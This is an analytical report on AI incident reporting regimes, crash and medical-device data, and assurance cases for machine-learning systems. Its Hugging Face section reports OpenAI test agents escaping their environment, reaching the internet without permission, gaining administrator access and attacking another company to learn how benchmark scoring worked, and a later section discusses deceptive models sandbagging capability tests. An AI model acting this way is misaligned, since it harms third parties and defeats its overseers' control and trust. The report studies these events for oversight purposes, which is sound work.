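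NHTSA also doesn't require companies to establish the cause of a crash. They must report before they have verified the facts, which gives NHTSA an early warning, and must send an update only if they learn something new. NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification because it would delay the reports and add to the companies' work. It investigates some crashes itself, as it did with Pony.ai, but not most of those reported.

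The form asks for the name of the automation version, but companies can give just a trade name, so outsiders may be unable to identify the software release even when the company does not claim confidentiality. Jäger and colleagues had to assume that all the cars in one group ran the same software.

The crash data exclude near misses because NHTSA decided that collecting them would be too burdensome, so some well-documented failures are missing. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the repair worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so a search of the crash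 data would not have found these incidents.

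## Incident reports from other AI systems

American companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles, but no similar national rule covers AI systems in general. Records of how chatbots, hiring software and AI agents have failed are scattered across databases of news stories, reports required by a few laws, and published investigations of particular events. These sources miss different failures, and they rarely include how often people used the system.

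### Databases built from press reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event in which someone suffers harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The harm can be intangible, such as discrimination. In their survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase found only two databases meant to collect all public reports of such harm.

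The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a media report, and editors, some of them volunteers, review and index it. By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents. The editors classify incidents by the system's goals, methods and failures under one scheme and by the harm under another.

The AIAAIC Repository, which covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents, also relies on media reports. It had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023, about twice as many as the AI Incident Database, probably in part because it includes controversies as well as incidents. It classifies harms as internal or external to the organisation that built or used the system. Dixon and Frase conclude that the two databases' different definitions make them hard to compare. The OECD runs a third collection, which uses software to find and classify incidents in the news.

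Entries also vary in how much they cover. Among the incidents that volunteers submitted in May and June 2023, one concerned an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that gave harmful diet advice. Another concerned the federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which by then involved more than 736 reported crashes.

News coverage determines most of what these databases contain. A crash on a public street has witnesses, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. Journalists also seldom know which version of a model was running or what data it was trained on, so readers of an entry usually can't connect the failure to a particular component.

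### What an incident count can show

Hong and colleagues cleaned the AI Incident Database's records up to October 2021 for their study of AI reliability. They judged that 72 of 126 incidents concerned reliability, and 29 of those involved a death or an injury. Zheng and colleagues report that they also used text mining to look for the variables that contributed most to the incidents.

The 29 cases show that unreliable AI systems have hurt people, and an engineer can look through them for hazards to test. They do not show that 40% of reliability failures cause death or injury, because journalists may report harmful failures more often than harmless ones. For example, if journalists reported half of all failures that hurt someone and one in a thousand of the rest (invented figures), the 29 harmful and 43 harmless incidents would represent 58 harmful failures and 43,000 harmless ones, so the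 true share would be about 0.1%.

The number of entries for a product is roughly

entries = uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database

Products with very different failure rates can therefore have the same number of entries, as these invented figures show:

| Product | Uses | Failure rate | Share of failures that reach the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo app | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 10 |
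| Chat service | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Delivery robot | 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 10 |

Dixon and Frase show that recorded incidents have grown rapidly since 2010, but more use, more press interest or worse systems could each have caused the growth.

The figure of 72 also depends on how the researchers defined a reliability problem. Having two people classify the same incidents separately would show how much the result depends on who classifies them, but their agreement has to be compared with chance. Hong and colleagues found that 57% of incidents were reliability problems. If two people each gave that label to 57% of incidents at random, they would agree on 51% of all the incidents.

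### Reports that the law requires

Legal reporting duties can reveal failures that no journalist has heard of. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure.

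| Law | When the duty applies | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Normally 15 days at most, and less for a death | National authorities |
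| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The state |

In July 2026, an amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

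California requires little information in an incident report. According to the law's text as published by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. These fields do not include the model version, how many times the developer had run the model in the same way, or the safeguards in place. Members of the public can use the same reporting system.

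The definition of an incident is narrow. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it covers, for example, harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury. A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers does not meet the second condition if nobody is hurt.

Outsiders will see only part of what developers submit. California exempts the reports from its public records law, although officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Researchers could learn from these about kinds of failure, but without the developer's name they could not easily connect a failure to a benchmark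 score or an earlier version of the model. The EU's law treats reports as confidential and does not require their publication.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It concludes that the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

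### Medical devices

Medical devices have one of the longest records of compulsory incident reporting. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports with personal details removed, so researchers can read individual accounts.

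*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports about machine-learning medical devices from 2015 to October 2021. A patient was harmed in 16% of them, and another 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm. Problems with the device's input data contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% of the reports concerned how people used a device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of problems with the device itself.

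A developer who tested only the algorithm could therefore miss both the most commonly reported problem and the one most often linked to harm. But the figures also depend on which problems people notice. A nurse can see that a scanner has produced an unusable image. If the image is good but the algorithm overlooks a tumour, it may be months before anyone realises, and by then the doctor may not suspect the software.

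Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the reports for about 950 devices and concluded that the reporting system is not good enough for assessing the safety and effectiveness of machine-learning devices. Reporting is compulsory and the database is public, but it does not record how many patients each device has examined, so the reports alone cannot give a failure rate per patient.

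### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. The public record is unusually detailed because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts.

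Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it traced the attack to its agents. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

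A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have brought this report forward. Fifteen days from 20 July is 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Better monitoring would have helped more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

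On 26 August OpenAI (2026) published a 37-page technical report that traces the events, explains what OpenAI thinks caused them and lists planned changes. Forlini points out that it omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and contains no code or real examples of the agents' messages. OpenAI's shorter summary, published with the technical report, does quote some of the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face's report, from July, contained code and evidence from its systems.

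The most useful finding for other developers is that agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not solve a task. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks, and give their agents an acceptable way to stop, without knowing how often such an attack would happen.

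### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

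They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI set the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, that estimate has a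 margin of error of about six percentage points.

Wijk and colleagues used the transcripts to correct a plausible explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators, working from traces in their own systems, believed that the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they wrongly believed that it would check how they had obtained those answers. A company that accepted the investigators' explanation might only hide its answer keys, and the agents' main reason for attacking would remain.

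This finding depends on transcripts so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. They checked what they could by hand, but say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident.

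Their figures can also mislead a reader who treats each agent as a separate trial. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recruited and directed one another, so the 700 are statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent failures, and dividing 700 by the number launched does not give the probability that an agent will attack another company. The tests also ran with reduced safeguards, and some agents had enough computing power to continue for days, so the results provide little evidence about the rate in ordinary use.

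### What outsiders still could not check

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase other passages. It did not publish the transcripts, so readers have to trust the investigators' judgement about what is missing.

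Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment either. The investigators could not run the internal model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted. They could describe the agents' instructions, but testing whether different wording would have prevented the attack would require both the full prompt and the model.

The agreed scope excluded several important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, how far the agents had penetrated the computers they attacked, and whether OpenAI's planned changes would work. Wijk and colleagues also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publication. One of those claims is that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The investigators thought some of these safeguards would probably have blocked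 many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

The end date left another gap. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages before then, but they had no transcripts from that week to check.

The investigators also disclose a conflict of interest that affects any investigation by invitation. They knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader who commented on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence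 that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. An investigation on those terms would not need an invitation, but it would take longer. METR says a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How many incidents stayed out of view

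California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. The court has not tested these allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the figures are right and both counts use the same definition, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents.

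The attorney general also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of the other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has a point about comparisons between companies, because closer monitoring raises the number of incidents recorded, as it does for driver-assistance crashes.

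California's reporting law would not have closed this gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the same incident was reportable in the EU, although future ones may not be. Incident counts from California and the EU could therefore differ even if developers reported everything each law required.

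Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers could then discover more incidents, but the public would learn of them only if the law also widened what developers must report and what the state publishes.

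### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

Dixon and Frase argue that no single way of collecting reports is enough. They propose a common national framework that would require organisations to report certain incidents, let them report others voluntarily, and let members of the public, including journalists, report what they saw. All three channels would use the same basic fields and classification. An independent agency would investigate the most serious incidents.

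The best evidence cited for compulsory reporting comes from American hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received only 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The difference exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

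Their road safety example has a similar problem. Federal regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in less than two years after reporting became compulsory. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is for investigations and the second is for reports, which also covered more kinds of system.

Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with making surgery safer. After the state introduced new procedures, operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop at least that large would happen about 14% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed, so one year's figures are weak evidence that surgery became safer.

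The case for several reporting channels is still convincing, because each one misses incidents for a different reason. Hugging Face could report the attack because it was the victim and noticed. No outsider could have reported an agent that broke a rule inside OpenAI's own systems, so the public can learn of such incidents only from the developer or an investigator with legal powers. But a patient or a rejected job applicant may notice harm that the developer never hears about.

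Extra reporting channels help little if they all use the same narrow definition of an incident. California already accepts reports from developers and the public, but the attack on Hugging Face fell outside its definition regardless of who reported it. The state would gain more by lowering the threshold to include unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, even when nobody is hurt, than by adding channels.

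Separate channels also make it possible to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose developers report 80 incidents in a year and the public reports 40, with 20 on both lists (invented figures). The developers' list contains half of the public's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 160, and 60 of them are on neither list. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents are probably more likely to appear on both, in which case the true total would be higher than 160.

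This calculation depends on recognising when two reports describe the same event. Officials could match the full reports, but researchers who have only California's anonymised summaries could do so only if the summaries keep the date and enough detail to identify the event.

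## Generic assurance cases

A crash report or a benchmark score supports a claim about a component only if an argument connects the two. An assurance case sets out that argument, but writing one from scratch takes a lot of work. The engineers who called for shared data in 2019 also hoped to contribute generic cases that developers could complete with the claims and evidence for their own systems. In 2021 Adelard published a set of these templates by Bloomfield and colleagues.

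### Claims, arguments and evidence

The templates use the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. An engineer draws the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Arguments connect each claim to the narrower claims or evidence below it. Any claim without a justification becomes an assumption.

CAE limits arguments to five kinds of step, or building blocks, which came from an analysis of real safety cases. Each step has a side claim, which gives the reason for accepting it. For a pedestrian detector, the steps might look like this:

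| Block | What it does | Example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Reliable at night" becomes "misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres at night" | A detector that meets this limit is good enough for the car |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The detector meets the limit on dry nights and on wet nights | The car will not use it in other conditions, such as snow |
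| Substitution | Moves a claim to an equivalent object | A result for the test car's camera also applies to the production car's | The two cameras produce equivalent images |
| Calculation or proof | Derives a value | At most 13 misses among 300 pedestrians gives 95% confidence in the 7% limit | The 300 encounters are independent and representative |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A test report records nine misses among 300 pedestrians | The report is trustworthy |

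Side claims need the closest reading. Checking that nine is less than 13 is easy, but showing that the 300 encounters are representative requires an operational profile. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but they say a real case would have to state and justify them.

### What makes a case generic

A generic assurance case contains ready-made reasoning, to which the user adds the details of a particular system. For example, the top claim of Adelard's sensor template is that the "sensor has property P", and the user chooses P. The templates also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it.

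A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as another test in which the detector missed 40 of 300 pedestrians. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the test images came from the same streets as the training images, the test would be weak evidence that the detector is good.

Safety engineers have always had such doubts, but they often dealt with them without writing them down. Assurance 2.0, the method behind the templates, makes these doubts, called defeaters, part of the case. The engineer attaches each one to the claim it threatens and either answers it, explains why it doesn't apply, or records it as a remaining doubt. Adelard collected defeaters at two 2020 workshops whose participants included British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

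In most of the suggested answers, developers gather more evidence, simplify the design, narrow the claim, or change the argument, for instance by showing that a component rarely fails instead of trying to prove it correct.

### The five Adelard templates

The overall claim is that a system is acceptably safe. Adelard divides it into three parts: the safety requirements cover everything necessary, the system meets them when it enters service, and it will go on meeting them. Five templates then deal with the topics that machine learning makes difficult:

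| Template | What the user has to show | A listed doubt | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They are well defined, complete and valid | Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of a network | Run more tests of that requirement |
| Hazard analysis | Suitable people used suitable methods, and found the relevant scenarios, causes and controls | The likelihood of a machine-learning failure is hard to estimate | Assume the worst case, and begin with limited use |
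| Safety monitor | Simple checks detect trouble, and the vehicle can recover | The sensor and the monitor fail in the same situations | Give the monitor a different type of input |
| Learned sensor | Development and trials together show that it has the required property | The trials leave out critical situations | Add tests based on known incidents |
| Adaptation and change | Changes are suitable, developers make them correctly, and the organisation can handle future ones | Tests for a retrained component are hard to define | Analyse the effects of the change, and test more |

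The monitor template is meant for components too complex to verify. One kind of check detects difficult surroundings, such as bad weather, another detects signs of trouble inside the network, and a third detects outputs that break fixed limits. Monitoring works only if engineers can describe a set of conditions in which the vehicle is both safe and useful, and can detect when it leaves them. An output check on a pedestrian detector could reject a pedestrian who appears to be four metres tall, but it cannot catch a missed pedestrian, because there is no output to check.

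The change template has to allow for several software versions on the road at once, and for the possibility that not updating is riskier than updating. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge how hard retraining is to justify. In their worked diagram, they leave open the doubt about retesting a changed network because the evidence may not be enough to remove it.

The five templates were written with two uses in mind, a vehicle carrying equipment over fairly easy ground and a surveillance drone. They leave the role of human operators and the assurance of machine-learning software platforms largely to later work, so a developer who completed all five would still have to write important parts of the case.

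### The sensor template for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a developer claims that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres on country roads at night. SMIRK's developers set this limit for their own component, but all the results below are invented.

One branch of the case covers development. In it, the developer argues that the algorithm suits the task, the software tools are sound, the data are adequate, and competent staff followed a good training process. The main result comes from the test in which the detector missed nine of 300 pedestrians. The other branch covers trials, in which the detector missed 60 of 2,000 simulated pedestrians, or 3%.

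The template's defeaters for the development branch include over-training, in which a network learns details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. This doubt applies if the training and test images came from the same roads. To answer it, the developer tests the detector on 300 pedestrians from roads absent from the training data. The detector misses 11, within the limit of 13, so over-training is no longer a reason to doubt the claim. An outsider could check this without access to the network, using a list of the roads in each dataset and the result for each pedestrian.

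For the trial branch, one listed defeater is that the simulation may not be realistic enough. The developer stages 200 encounters with a dummy on a test track and reproduces each one in the simulator:

| | Found on the track | Missed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the simulator | 184 | 10 |
| Missed in the simulator | 2 | 4 |

The detector missed 14 dummies on the track (7%) but only six in the simulator (3%). The two tests gave different results for twelve encounters, and in ten of these the detector missed the dummy only on the track. If the tests were equally hard, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The doubt therefore remains, and the developer cannot take the 2,000 simulated encounters at face value.

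If all ten of those track misses happened in rain, the developer could narrow the claim to dry nights, provided that the car does not rely on the detector in the rain. The developer would then have to repeat the comparison on new dry-weather encounters, because removing the bad results from the old set would make the simulator look better than it is.

Even if that comparison went well, some doubt would remain, because a dummy on a track differs from a person stepping out from behind a van. The two branches may also share a gap, such as too few people in dark coats, in which case their errors would not be independent. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the side claim about combining the branches as extremely important and technically challenging. They suggest conservative Bayesian inference, with the prior belief based on the development evidence and the trials used as the test record.

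At several points in this case, shared data could replace something that an outsider would otherwise have to take from the developer:

| Point in the case | The developer's assertion | Shared data that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | It suits the task | Test results and failure records from other systems that use it |
| Software tools | They have no serious faults | Public code, and other people's analyses of it |
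| Test data | They are separate from the training data | The places and dates in both sets, with the result for each test item |
| Simulator | It behaves like the road | Paired results from the simulator and the track |
| List of doubts | It is complete | Crash and incident reports from similar systems |
| Combined confidence | The two branches together are enough | A record of how often similar claims held up in use |

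Shared data can also strengthen doubts about an assurance argument. In results that Bloomfield and colleagues cite from MOT16, a public set of pedestrian videos, one tracker found 76% of individual appearances but almost entirely lost 22% of the pedestrians, far more than if its misses had been independent. A developer who argues that forty images of each pedestrian give a new detector forty independent chances would need evidence that it behaves differently from this tracker.

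### AMLAS and templates for general-purpose AI

The University of York's AMLAS process, which SMIRK's developers followed, addresses many of the same topics as Adelard's sensor template but is arranged in the order of development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, and then justify the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. They can return to an earlier stage when they find a problem. For example, if verification shows that a detector fails in low sun, they might revise the requirements and collect more images.

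Each stage has an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, whose goals, strategies and solutions roughly correspond to the claims, arguments and evidence in CAE. Curly brackets mark details the user must fill in, and a separate symbol marks claims that still need support.

AMLAS begins with the whole system because the same mistake can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway that correctly recognises a road sign but misjudges its position. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, the car might stop abruptly in fast traffic.

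The process is designed mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, not for language models. A safety case for a language model may have to cover risks with no equivalent in a road-sign detector. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli (who also worked on AMLAS) and Morgan (2026) criticise the foundations of existing safety cases for frontier models. Their case study covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and capabilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

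The usual evidence that a model cannot help make a weapon is that it failed a set of tests, but a deceptive model might fail them on purpose. That possibility is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for believing the claim without showing that the model has the capability. More tests of the same kind would not rule it out. A developer who adapted the case study would need evidence that their model was trying to pass the tests, as well as test results for that model and its safeguards.

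In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for its own kind of model. It described them as outlines of an argument, and said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Compared with the other two approaches, they leave far more to the user:

| Template | What it fixes | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Adelard | How to divide the claims on five topics, with sample doubts and answers | The required property, the side claims, the evidence and the level of confidence |
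| AMLAS | The six stages, the documents that each one produces, and an argument pattern for each | The hazards of the whole system, the details in brackets and the evidence |
| Anthropic's sketches | The outline of the argument | Measurements, safeguards and the design of the experiments |

AMLAS is probably the easiest for a development team to follow, because the team can work through it in order. Adelard's templates are more useful to a reviewer because they list the objections.

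### Whether templates make cases better

One objection to templates is that a team under pressure can copy the standard claims, attach a document to each and never ask whether the reasoning fits its system. Paterson and colleagues accept that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, and they use patterns with explicit gaps to reduce the risk.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that templates differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. A template for a will needs little more than names and dates, while a word-processor template handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the author. They intend their templates as scaffolding and discuss at length how to adapt each argument. One of their criteria for a good template is whether users still think beyond it.

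That reply is only partly convincing, because users can fill in a list of doubts mechanically too. Adelard's hazard-analysis template lists ten doubts, and the suggested answers to five of them involve consulting suitably qualified people. Another of the ten is that such people are hard to find. A reviewer could check whether the completed case contains doubts that are not in the template. If it doesn't, the team has probably not thought hard enough about its own system.

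Critics also object that people who write safety cases want approval, and so look for evidence in favour. The definition that Anthropic adopted from the UK AI Safety Institute even requires a case to be "compelling". Assurance 2.0 addresses this objection by requiring writers to record reasons against the claim, called defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim. These methods work best when someone else looks for the objections, since the people who designed a test are less likely to notice what it left out.

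The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can reliably calculate confidence in a whole case. Suppose a case depends on 100 claims, and an assessor is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 37%. If they tend to be true or false together, it could be as high as 99%, and if nothing is assumed about how they are related, it could be as low as zero. The calculation also leaves out doubts that nobody has listed.

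Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence an open research topic. They expect engineers will usually have to judge whether the remaining doubts still matter, though they think numbers may be practical for narrower claims, such as a failure rate. This is the sensible approach, because a single percentage for a whole case would look more precise than it is, and a regulator can learn more about what could go wrong from a list of open doubts.

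The evidence that templates help is mostly feedback from people who have used or reviewed them. Adelard reports that a wide audience received its templates well, and it planned to try them on a specific vehicle. Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. This shows that people find the templates usable, but not that the templates produce better cases. A direct test would be to give several teams the same system with planted flaws, let half the teams use a template, and count the flaws each team finds.

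### Which cases exist, and who can see them

SMIRK's safety case is still the most complete public example in this field, but its developers risked less by publishing it than a company with cars on the road would.

California's 2026 rules require companies applying for a permit to give the state a comprehensive description of their safety case. The California DMV says the description should explain how the evidence supports the case, but companies need not submit all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. They must also state which standards and methods they used. The DMV does not prescribe any, because it recognises no single overarching standard for automated driving. It removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because companies have to keep refining the case for as long as the system is in use.

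Reading every document behind a large case would be impractical, but a regulator that sees only a description has to rely on the company's account of its own evidence. California could ask for an index of the evidence and check a random sample. As with a sample of benchmark problems, checking ten items would probably reveal widespread faults but could easily miss faults that affect only a few items.

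In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI proposed using safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

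The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors its actions. According to 卜's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team would look for weaknesses, assess the risk independently and write a dissenting report, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would have to be ready to pause all affected runs.

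The dissenting report responds well to the worry that authors argue for their own side, and it applies the idea of defeaters to a whole case. Its weakness is that the dissenter, the training team and the leaders all work for the same company. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the case, which could matter more if the auditors are independent. They would also let the public see the findings of investigations into serious incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this type of training and not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

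By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). An outsider cannot learn from that statement alone how many runs the safety cases covered or whether anyone used a veto.

### What a reader can check without the evidence

A published argument is useful even when the evidence behind it is private. A reader can look for gaps between a claim and its parts, such as a case that covers dry and wet nights but not fog. They can also look for unjustified side claims, unresolved doubts, and test results from a different software version or place than the claim covers.

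Readers can also check the arithmetic in a generic case. In an example of a claim that might be feasible, Bloomfield and colleagues use a record of 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles to claim, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle would average at most 89 crashes per million miles. Recalculating gives a limit of about 90, so the figure is reasonable. But the calculation counts every disengagement as a crash and assumes that drivers took over whenever a crash was coming, and neither assumption appears in the claim.

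The claim is also far too weak to show that the vehicle is safe, since they put the figure for conventional cars at about two crashes per million miles. Elsewhere in the same report they give 4.7. The two figures may count different things, such as crashes and the vehicles involved in them, but anyone using the comparison would need to know which one matches the data. A reader can find these problems without seeing the disengagement records.

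The same reader could not tell whether there were really 110 disengagements or whether the company had left out an unfavourable test. A false report can fit into a sound argument, and only someone with access to the original records could expose it.

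## Why the data stay private, and how they could be published

An outsider would need the original records to check a developer's argument, including camera logs and records of near misses and failed tests. Companies seldom release more of these than the law requires. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues asked people who work on automated vehicles why. They conclude that a lack of reasons to share is a bigger obstacle than a lack of tools.

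### What people in the industry said

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Six worked in the conventional car industry, and six, including a university professor, specialised in automated driving. Most were engineers or researchers.

All twelve saw benefits in sharing. One complained that many companies' cars repeatedly record the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. But none of them reported using another organisation's crash or near-crash data to design a vehicle. They used public datasets mainly for publicity, training and benchmarks.

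They worried most that the data would show competitors how they work. A collection of near-crashes reveals which events a company considers dangerous. For example, one engineer's team looked for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist often ends up there after a serious collision. Sensor readings can reveal the design of an unreleased sensor. Images that engineers add to the training set after a failure show where the detector is weak. The records can also raise questions of legal fault, for instance when a driver was looking at a phone.

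Public datasets don't link a component's failures to its training data, partly because that link, though very useful to an assessor, would be just as useful to a competitor.

The data are also expensive to produce. One interviewee described an in-house labelling operation of 600 to 700 people. Another said there was no easy way to find the 20 situations in which a vehicle had struggled most. Privacy seemed a smaller obstacle, since most of the interviewees' companies already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may even be an "excuse".

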